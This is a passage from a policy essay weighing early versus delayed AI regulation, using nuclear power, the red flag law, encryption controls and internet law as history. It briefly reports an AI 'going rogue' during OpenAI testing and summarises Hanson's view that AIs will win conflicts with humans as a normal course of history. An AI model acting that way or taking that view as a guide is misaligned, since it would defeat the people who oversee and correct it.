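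Shulman's position is a good answer to the assumption that anyone who fears AI must support immediate restrictions, but it does not justify delaying diplomacy. The nuclear powers needed more than twenty years to reach their treaty, so governments that want a binding agreement in place for a period of a few months have to negotiate most of it beforehand.

### Regulating without knowing the odds

Tokson (2024), a law professor, defends early rules more directly in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article on the website Lawfare. He is answering Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. When a technology carries a real but unmeasurable risk of catastrophe, he recommends the "maximin"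 rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

On the model's original figures, the worst outcome of acting now is a loss of 720, if the danger is real and the rules avert only part of it. The worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 1,000, if no warning comes. Maximin therefore favours acting now, and would do so until K, the cost of the rules, reached 300, fifteen times its original value. Because maximin ignores probability, it would favour acting now even if the danger had only a one in a million chance of being real.

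Tokson avoids that absurdity by applying the rule only to risks that are more than trivial, so he needs at least a rough value for p. He says a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. In the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, between 38 and 51 per cent did so, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figure makes the risk more than trivial.

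Tokson has a good reply to people who want exact odds before they regulate anything. But Hanson and Ball argue instead that people will soon know more and will still have time to act. Maximin ignores w, the quantity their argument depends on, and Tokson offers little evidence that a wait-and-see policy would be too late. Maximin can also support waiting if the worst result of regulation is bad enough. Hanson fears that rules inspired by vague dangers can stop a technology permanently, as he thinks they nearly did with nuclear power.

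### What Hanson and Ball say now

Hanson has not changed his mind. In *AI is Acceleration* (February 2026), he writes that recent events have taught us little about the social effects of AI, and that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may bring sooner. He expects wages to fall below what a human can live on once AIs can replace nearly all human labour, and advises people to insure themselves against losing their jobs. He regards AIs as our descendants, and expects them to change their values and win conflicts with us, as he says younger generations have always done with their elders. He argues that preventing this would take unprecedented powers over our descendants.

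Hanson's calm about AI therefore comes partly from his values. He sees a future in which AIs win their conflicts with humans as the normal course of history, while many people would count it as a very large L. That difference alone could lead someone who is convinced by his arguments about learning and innovation to disagree with him about waiting.

Ball's position has shifted further. After the veto, he told the Lawfare podcast that requiring companies to be open about their safety plans was a good idea. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a more modest successor to SB 1047 that relies largely on such openness. He explained on 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had convinced him that superhuman ability in mathematics and programming was close. He also predicted that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, without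 a new kind of design.

He notes that in the meantime no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. In his view, California waited a year, lost little and got a better law. One year without such a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare disasters, but lawmakers did use the delay to learn something.

Ball still thinks that government should mostly react to problems. He makes an exception where the danger is already well defined, as with quantum computers, which could break today's encryption. He would also strengthen defences against biological and cyber attacks now. But he thinks nobody yet knows enough to govern AI systems as a whole. For example, future models might remember more by reading much longer documents, or they might keep learning as people use them. Models that keep learning would need very different rules, and Ball fears that ambitious laws written today would lock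 in the wrong ones. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that AI will keep changing, so there will never be a perfect time to regulate it, and that starting early gives regulators time to correct their mistakes.

Ball was right that the government would not stay indifferent, as the White House intervened over Mythos in 2026. But Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026) reports that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no set threshold for doing so. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), he also criticises Trump's order on voluntary reviews of new models because he thinks it prepares the way for compulsory licences. He has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), that he will work on policy for OpenAI,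 which would need those licences.

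## Nuclear power, road engines and encryption: the case that early rules do lasting harm

Ball fears that an ambitious AI law would lock in the wrong rules, and Hanson fears that it could stop progress altogether. Both worry about a harm that is easier to miss than deaths caused by a product, because nobody can identify the people who would have lived longer if a rule had not stopped a useful product from being built.

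Hanson adds that people who would slow AI down to avoid a small risk of disaster assume that the same progress would still come later. He thinks growth is more fragile, and his main example is nuclear power. He says rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept it from reaching most of its potential for seventy years. The NIH loosened its genetic engineering rules within a few years, but if Hanson is right about nuclear power, we can't rely on regulators to do the same for AI. In the decision model, K, the cost of acting now, would then include everything the rules keep people from building.

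### What reactors cost before and after the 1970s

American nuclear plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). Costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for some plants finished after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Most of Pielke's cost figures, which are in 2010 dollars and exclude interest, come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), a study of 349 reactors.

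| Country | Construction cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, up to nearly $11,000 after 1979 | 40–60 months, later 150–200 |
| France | Modest rises within a series of similar plants, larger ones when the design changed | 65–90 months for the standard series |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 for most reactors begun in the 1970s, $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s | About 48 months on average |
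| South Korea | About $3,500 for the first reactor, $1,690 for those begun in 1997, slightly more since | 50–58 months, later 72–79 |

American rules changed a great deal in the same period. Federal regulators had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. A 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced them to revise their regulations, which affected 88 reactors already being licensed or built.

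IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) explains why changing the rules during construction is expensive. If a pipe has to pass through a beam, an engineer can easily allow for it on paper. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut a hole in it, or the engineer may have to redesign the whole piping system while other crews wait. A 1980 study found that workers on nuclear sites lost or wasted nearly 75 per cent of their hours. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident that opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

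Pielke concludes that the American cost increase was a policy choice, since other countries avoided it. This comparison is uncertain, partly because South Korea's figures come from the utility and were not independently audited. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, also object that Lovering and colleagues use data selectively and leave out interest. A company that takes fifteen years to build a plant pays interest throughout construction, before it sells any electricity.

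### How much of the rise was due to regulation

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. New safety rules were one cause, but so were poor management, late designs and low morale.

Researchers tried to measure the effect of safety rules on the cost of one component, the containment building (the airtight shell around the reactor). They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interrupting work on site. IFP presents this as the share of the increase for whole plants, but the analysis covered only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost. The full effect of regulation could be larger or smaller, because safety was also one of several reasons for redesigning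 the building.

The industry also had problems other than regulation. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) points out that growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 per cent a year to 3 per cent after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by the early 1980s they had at least 30 per cent more. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent. Some builders had also started work with only a tenth of the design finished, so they would have had to make changes even if the rules had stayed the same.

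American utilities made about 40 per cent of their reactor cancellations before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. This is good evidence that the accident did not end the nuclear boom by itself. But regulation may still have contributed, because the number of regulatory guides had grown sevenfold before the accident.

Some of the new rules were also necessary. IFP notes that designers did not account for earthquakes until a company proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. Engineers then found that severe earthquakes were possible in many more places than they had thought. A construction cost that leaves out earthquake protection understates what a safe plant should have cost.

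### Deaths from the fuels burned instead

Coal plants in normal operation emit air pollution that kills people, while reactors emit almost none. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of additional early deaths a year. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled about 100 reactors, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. Replacing all of these with coal would have caused roughly as many early deaths, but demand was growing so slowly that utilities did not need to replace them all.

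Some estimates are far higher. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) calculate that the slowdown in reactor construction after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they assume that countries would otherwise have kept building reactors at the earlier rate, adding 389 more plants.

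The American figure of 141 million years of life lost is hard to believe. If each early death took away ten years, that is about 14 million deaths, or 370,000 a year since Chernobyl. The National Research Council expected only thousands of deaths a year from replacing every American reactor with coal. American utilities had also stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their estimate literally, and they could not put a value on the accidents that building fewer reactors may have prevented.

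In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that 2.3 million early deaths after Three Mile Island were avoidable. They start from a goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000, which was already out of reach when utilities began cancelling orders in the 1970s.

Neither study separates the effect of rules from the effect of fear or lobbying. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, MPs sponsored by miners' unions spoke against it more often. Still, even the lowest of these estimates supports Hanson's basic point, since thousands of deaths a year is a very serious harm from rules that went further than safety required.

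### Why David Robinson wants AI to copy nuclear power

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and left the company in 2026. He argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI companies should take as much care as the nuclear industry. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He wants several layers of safeguards, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "careful, time-consuming planning" of releases.

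Robinson thinks OpenAI's habit of learning by trial and error no longer works, citing the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That week it also shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

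The history supports Robinson on how to run a dangerous plant. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material, whereas the reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable structure. After the 1979 accident, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one plant could ruin every utility. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends nuclear self-regulation as a model for AI companies, which he thinks are likewise "hostages of one another". The extra care did not stop reactors from increasing their output, which rose from about 56 per cent of the maximum in 1980 to about 90 per cent by the early 2000s.

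Hanson and Robinson can both be right, because Hanson is complaining about how hard it became to build new plants. But the care Robinson admires is expensive. IFP cites an estimate that quality-control requirements make up 41 per cent of the cost of structural steel in a nuclear plant, often because of paperwork and testing rather than stronger steel. If AI companies copied nuclear power's paperwork as well as its backup systems, they could have the same problem.

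A delay should cost an AI company less than it cost a nuclear utility. A half-built reactor earns nothing, while an AI company can keep selling its previous model while it retrains a faulty new one, with no physical rebuilding. The delay would hurt users more than the company, because they would wait longer for whatever the new model could do.

### The red flag law

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the usual example of a law that held back an invention. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses.

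Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, which had been in use for years, hauling farm machinery and heavy loads. They weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag from the national rules but kept the speed limits and the requirement that someone walk in front. Carl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886. In 1895 magistrates in Surrey fined John Henry Knight, who had built one of the first British petrol cars, under laws written for traction engines. The following year, Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour, which officials reduced to 12.

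The red flag law probably held back British car makers, but not for long. French and German companies began selling practical cars in about 1890, so the British lost perhaps six years. By 1913 Britain was making about 34,000 motor vehicles a year. France made more, but Germany, which had invented the car and had no such law, made fewer.

The law may have done more harm to steam. Around 1860 a few British engineers were building light steam carriages for passengers, but hardly anyone would buy one that was limited to walking pace. Nobody knows whether thirty years of work on them would have produced anything useful. Opponents of early rules have this kind of loss in mind, but nobody can measure it, so people can claim it was enormous or that there was none.

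### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, almost no one in the United States used it except the government. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

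Vermeer writes that the NSA first tried to stop public funding of encryption research, and then used arms-export rules against a scientific conference. Newspapers portrayed this as harassment, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried discussing its concerns openly with universities, and the universities agreed to let the NSA review some research before publication.

That agreement broke down as ordinary businesses began to need encryption. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies could not sell it abroad unless they stored a spare key for officials to use. In the 1990s the government regulated most of the internet lightly but still applied these controls to web browsers. Netscape's exported browsers used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to find one in eight days.

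The controls failed mainly because encryption is mathematics and software, which people can copy. Foreign companies could also sell strong products without American permission. In 1995 MIT Press published the code of an encryption program as a book, because the controls did not cover printed matter. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. By 2000, after pressure from Congress, the courts and the software industry, the government had dropped most of the controls.

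Vermeer thinks US export controls probably did limit the spread of strong encryption, but not among the determined users who worried the government most. The controls also cost American companies sales and slowed the use of encryption at home.

The controls also left weaknesses that outlasted them. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards so that American and foreign products could work together, and many systems still accepted it long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick a browser and a website into using this weak encryption, then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. In 2023 other researchers found a related weakness in radios that police forces use.

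Encryption is the best of the three cases for lasting harm, because repealing the rule did not repair the damage. An AI law that required a secret way into every model would carry the same risk, since criminals might find it too. Export controls on trained models could also fail as the encryption controls did, because models are as easy to copy as encryption software.

### Were these rules early?

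| Rule | State of the technology | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment buildings, 1950s and 1960s | The first commercial reactors | Engineers' concern about accidents that had not yet happened |
| Reactor rules of 1971–1978 | Dozens of plants already under construction | New knowledge of hazards, a court ruling and public opposition |
| Reactor rules after 1979 | Many plants half-built or running | An accident |
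| Locomotive Act of 1865 | Traction engines in common use, petrol cars unknown | Complaints about roads and frightened horses |
| Encryption controls on browsers in the 1990s | An old military tool with new commercial uses | The NSA's fear of losing intelligence |

Only the containment rules came early in the development of the technology they governed, and they worked. American officials began by promoting nuclear power. DailyAI quotes Willard Libby, a member of the commission that regulated the industry, who warned in 1955 that it might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Two years later, Congress limited how much the industry would have to pay after an accident. Utilities were building reactors cheaply in the 1960s, so the suppression has not lasted the seventy years Hanson claims.

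The expensive nuclear rules came after companies had rushed to build dozens of plants, so in the decision model much of their cost belongs to K′, the cost of late rules, rather than to K. Contrary to the usual lesson, this supports regulating earlier, because companies could have designed for the main safety requirements from the start if regulators had worked them out before the rush. Hanson could fairly reply that regulators in 1960 did not know enough to do this. But they could have learned about earthquakes before approving dozens of plants, since the hazard was natural and geologists could study it without building a reactor.

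The Locomotive Act and the encryption controls, by contrast, did harm because definitions written with one technology in mind also covered a later one. AI laws could do harm in the same way. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. As training becomes more efficient, that threshold could miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones, so the Act allows the European Commission to change it.

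How long a bad rule lasts seems to depend on who wants it gone. Car enthusiasts and software companies got the rules changed within a decade of having something to sell. American utilities had less reason to fight for easier nuclear licensing while they had too many power stations. AI data centres have given them more reason, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute warns that the push to power AI is undermining nuclear regulation, including through plans to use generative AI to speed up licensing. AI companies are rich and well connected, so they should find it easier than the nuclear industry did to remove a rule that restricts them.

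### Expiry dates and reviews

One answer to the fear of permanent rules is to make them expire unless lawmakers renew them. Suppose the decision model's K of 20 is a burden of 1 a year for twenty years, and the law expires after five years unless the danger has proved real. The law then has a 90 per cent chance of expiring, so the expected burden falls from 20 to 6.5. Waiting is now the better choice only if the chance of warning in time, w, is above about 0.41, compared with 0.17 on the original figures.

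The calculation assumes that lawmakers let only unnecessary rules expire. Suppose instead that, when the danger is real, they also let the law lapse half the time, and that all the harm would come after the fifth year. The total expected loss from acting now is then 90.75, slightly more than the 90 for a law with no expiry date, so a badly timed lapse can cancel the whole benefit of including one.

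Lawmakers have also often renewed temporary laws as a matter of routine. Parliament wrote the red flag law to last only a few years, then kept extending it through bills that renewed expiring laws. Congress set some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, but kept renewing them until 2020. But it let its ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004 after ten years, when gun owners' groups were strong and researchers still disagreed about whether the ban had worked.

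Utah put an expiry date on its 2024 AI law, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The law was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed it, so that most businesses have to disclose their use of AI only if a customer clearly asks. The deadline at least gave legislators an occasion to correct the law. But a disclosure rule costs businesses little and few people oppose it, so Utah's experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a law that could block a powerful model.

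A review clause is weaker, because the law stays in force whatever the review finds. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to check annually whether the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Pressure from industry and member governments did more to prompt the proposal than the review clause did.

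Expiry dates suit technical requirements, which become outdated. They are more dangerous for rules about who may command AI systems or shut them down, because the people those rules restrain may be much stronger by the time the rules need renewing. The US Constitution avoids this problem with army funding by putting the deadline on the power itself. Funding can last no more than two years, so the army loses its money if Congress does nothing. Lawmakers could do the same with AI by making a company's licence to run its most dangerous systems expire, while keeping the rule that requires the licence in force.

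## The internet and social media: do early choices become permanent?

An expiry date does little good if lawmakers keep renewing the law. In 1998 the US Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, to help a young industry. It renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, when that industry included some of the richest companies in the world.

People on both sides of the AI debate think early decisions shaped the internet for decades, but they disagree about whether the results were good. Some credit light American regulation with creating a world-leading industry, and want AI to have the same start. Others say Congress left social media alone until the companies were too strong and people's habits too settled to change.

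### What Washington decided in the 1990s

Under American law, a newspaper can be liable for a libel it prints, but a bookshop is usually liable only if it knew about the libel. Judges had trouble deciding whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop. In 1991 a federal court cleared CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy removed offensive posts. A company therefore took a greater legal risk if it moderated its forums.

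Congress dealt with this in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what other people post there, and the service can remove posts in good faith without becoming liable for the rest. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright. In 1997 an appeals court read the section very broadly, ruling that AOL was immune from a lawsuit over malicious posts that gave a man's phone number, even though he had repeatedly complained to the company. Because other courts followed, much of companies' protection comes from that ruling.

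The same year, the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which argued that knowing when not to act was at least as important as knowing when to act. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Clinton told federal agencies to follow the framework and encourage industry to regulate itself, according to the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). Clinton's *Message to Internet Users on Electronic Commerce* (1997) compared the new technology to steam and electricity, as many writers on AI do today.

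### The case that light rules built an industry

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants Congress to treat AI as it treated the early internet. He made his case at a May 2025 hearing, recorded in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger, mainly because of technology and shale gas. He also praised the internet tax ban for keeping states from dividing up the market, though he remembered it as lasting ten years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce endorsed the comparison on behalf of business in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025).

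Cruz's figure is about right at market exchange rates. But the two economies are still close in size after adjusting for lower prices in Europe, and since 1993 the American population has grown by about 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for the European Union's. The United States also had more venture capital, a large market with one main language, and the universities and military research that had produced the internet.

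In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he wrongly says Europe chose a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach". The EU's main law on online services, passed in 2000, forbade member countries from requiring prior approval. It also protected companies from liability for what users posted until the companies knew it was illegal. Europe had stricter rules on personal data from 1995, but its toughest ones took effect in 2018, when American companies already dominated.

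The case for Section 230 itself is stronger. A site with millions of users can't check every post, and few sites would have risked hosting so much if each libel could lead to a lawsuit. But a 1998 copyright law requires sites to remove infringing material when its owner complains, and YouTube grew enormous under that rule. The industry could probably have coped with a similar duty for some other harms, although such duties also lead companies to remove lawful posts to be safe.

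AI companies have grown quickly without any clear protection of this kind. A chatbot composes its own answers, and Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that the law doesn't cover those answers.

### The fight over state AI laws

Cruz and his allies used President Trump's tax and spending bill to try to ban states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state ones. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican worried about child safety laws, agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban (Reuters, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*,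 2025), with Cruz in the majority.

By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass a ban, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They failed again, and in December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override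 state law.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The 2024 law is a poor example of an early rule that nobody can remove, because a rich industry with the federal government on its side removed it in two years.

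Congress has considered several compromises since then. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Cruz and two other senators were negotiating a stronger bargain that would let the federal government block unsafe models, legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her own framework with a federal role in testing.

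By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. But Democrats will take control of the House in January, and on 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states go further than the federal law but not do less. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

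Supporters of a single national rule reasonably complain that the strictest large state can end up making policy for the whole country, because a company usually sells the same model in every state. A federal law that bars stricter state rules solves this problem but creates a worse one if it turns out to be too weak, because only Congress can then correct it. A federal minimum that states can exceed keeps other options open, though companies have to pay lawyers to help them comply with as many as fifty sets of rules. The three-year limit in the June draft was an attempt to avoid this tradeoff, but the internet tax ban was also supposed to last three years, and Congress eventually made it permanent.

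### The case that Congress waited too long

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by admitting that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media". IAPP's *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails* reports that he wanted Congress to act on AI before the threats became real. Two months later, he said the mistake had been "to delay and disregard the danger" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

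People who had worked for the platforms made similar arguments. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress and the press thousands of internal documents in 2021. In one, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. David Evan Harris, who had worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, testified at a September 2024 hearing on AI, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. He called voluntary self-regulation a myth but thought there was still time to pass binding rules on AI.

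In 2026 a witness used the argument against overriding state laws, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that the proposal to freeze state AI law put Congress in a "structurally equivalent moment" to the one that produced Section 230. On this view, Congress protected an industry before anyone knew what it would do, and injured families later found that they could not sue. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230* records a more cautious witness, Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, who said the section was "not sacrosanct" but that she had yet to see a better alternative.

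It is hard to know what Congress would have done about social media if it had acted early. In 2006, when MySpace was the biggest social network, the House voted 410–15 to make schools and libraries that received federal money for internet access block such sites for children. The bill died in the Senate. Its supporters were worried about adults who used the sites to find victims. The features that people now complain about most, such as endless feeds chosen by an algorithm, barely existed. This suggests that an early law would have missed the main problem, which fits the part of Collingridge's dilemma about how hard it is to predict a technology's effects early on.

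Yet the 2006 bill might have done some good by accident. Cruz now wants to keep children under 13 off social media and make federally funded schools block it, which is close to what the House voted for twenty years earlier. He sees this as consistent with light-touch regulation because he favours narrow laws against harms that people can already see.

Company power was only one cause of the long delay. Republicans mostly complained that platforms removed too much speech, and Democrats that they removed too little. The First Amendment also limits what any law can require, and courts have blocked several state laws under it. These obstacles would have existed in 2006 too.

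### Evidence that companies kept to themselves

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful use of this history. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report after he vetoed SB 1047. It uses the histories of the internet, tobacco and energy to argue that early design choices persist and that companies may hide what they know.

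Their internet case concerns security. Engineers designed the first networks for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and disabled or slowed 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but did little about the weaknesses he had exposed, and by 2002 the flaws had "effectively become locked in".

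The report is less convincing on the cost. It mentions millions of dollars a year, then puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which for the United States would be roughly $260 billion to $1.2 trillion. Much of that loss presumably comes from scams, which work by fooling people, so better network design would not have stopped them.

Tobacco companies had their own research confirming that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed that the science was uncertain. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The US Surgeon General linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, and two years later packets had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous". The federal law that introduced this warning also barred states from requiring stronger ones on packets, such as the skull and crossbones South Dakota had considered. Most of the companies' documents came out through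 lawsuits, which the four largest companies settled in 1998 for more than $200 billion, to be paid over 25 years.

The energy case is similar. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute warned it that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later made mostly accurate forecasts of global warming while the company called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 an engineer told an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

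The tobacco and energy cases are more relevant to warning than to lock-in. The companies kept the evidence from everyone else, which lowered the chance of warning in time (w in the decision model). Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protection, outside testing and reports of harmful incidents, which are the sort of modest early measures that raise w.

The report avoids accusing AI companies of copying tobacco companies. Many AI developers publish their safety tests, including alarming results, which no cigarette maker did. But a 2024 index of 14 developers gave them an average score of only 15 per cent for openness about how their models affect users. Tobacco companies were most secretive about how their products affected users. The report's cases were also chosen because it seemed that regulation could have changed the outcome, so they can't show how often early action makes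 a difference.

### What stayed fixed and what changed late

A rule can last for thirty years because nobody can change it, which is lock-in, or because most people still prefer it. The early choices in this history lasted for different reasons, and it mattered a great deal who had to act to change them.

| Early choice | Who has to act to change it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages without encryption | Each website, separately | Most page visits have been encrypted for years |
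| An address system with room for about 4.3 billion addresses | Networks, device makers and websites together | About half of Google's users have the replacement, which engineers first published in 1995 |
| Section 230 | Congress, or courts that read it more narrowly | One major amendment, in 2018 |
| Federal ban on stronger state warnings on cigarette packets, 1965 | Congress | Still in force |
| Three-year ban on internet access taxes, 1998 | Congress | Permanent since 2016 |

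The first two rows both concern the internet's original design, but encryption spread much faster than the new addresses. A website could add encryption without waiting for anyone else. From about 2015 it could do so for free, and browsers soon began to label sites without encryption "not secure". A network gains little from the new addresses until most other networks use them too. Bommasani and colleagues are right that some early technical choices become hard to change, but their account makes the internet's flaws sound more permanent than many of them were.

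Congress has been slow to change the law on social media. Wake Up To Politics' *Congress never regulated social media* exaggerates only slightly. In 2018 Congress removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly help sex traffickers, and in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent. In 2024 it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the American business or close it, but Trump put off enforcing the order for a year while some 170 million Americans kept using the app. That delay is probably the best evidence for the view that popularity makes a service hard to control.

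Other governments went further. Britain and the EU now require large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from having social media accounts, and companies removed about 4.7 million accounts within weeks. Many young Australians found ways around the ban, so it seems harder to change people's habits than to remove their accounts. Still, governments were able to pass these laws even when the companies were at their richest.

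American juries have also held platforms liable without new legislation from Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Kids Online* summarises two verdicts from 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of children. In California, another found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their platforms to be addictive. Section 230 did not block the California case because it concerned the design of the products rather than what users had posted. Blackburn complained at the same hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*, that companies had hidden behind the section for too long. Higher courts could still overturn the verdicts, but thousands of similar claims are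 pending.

### How much harm the delay did

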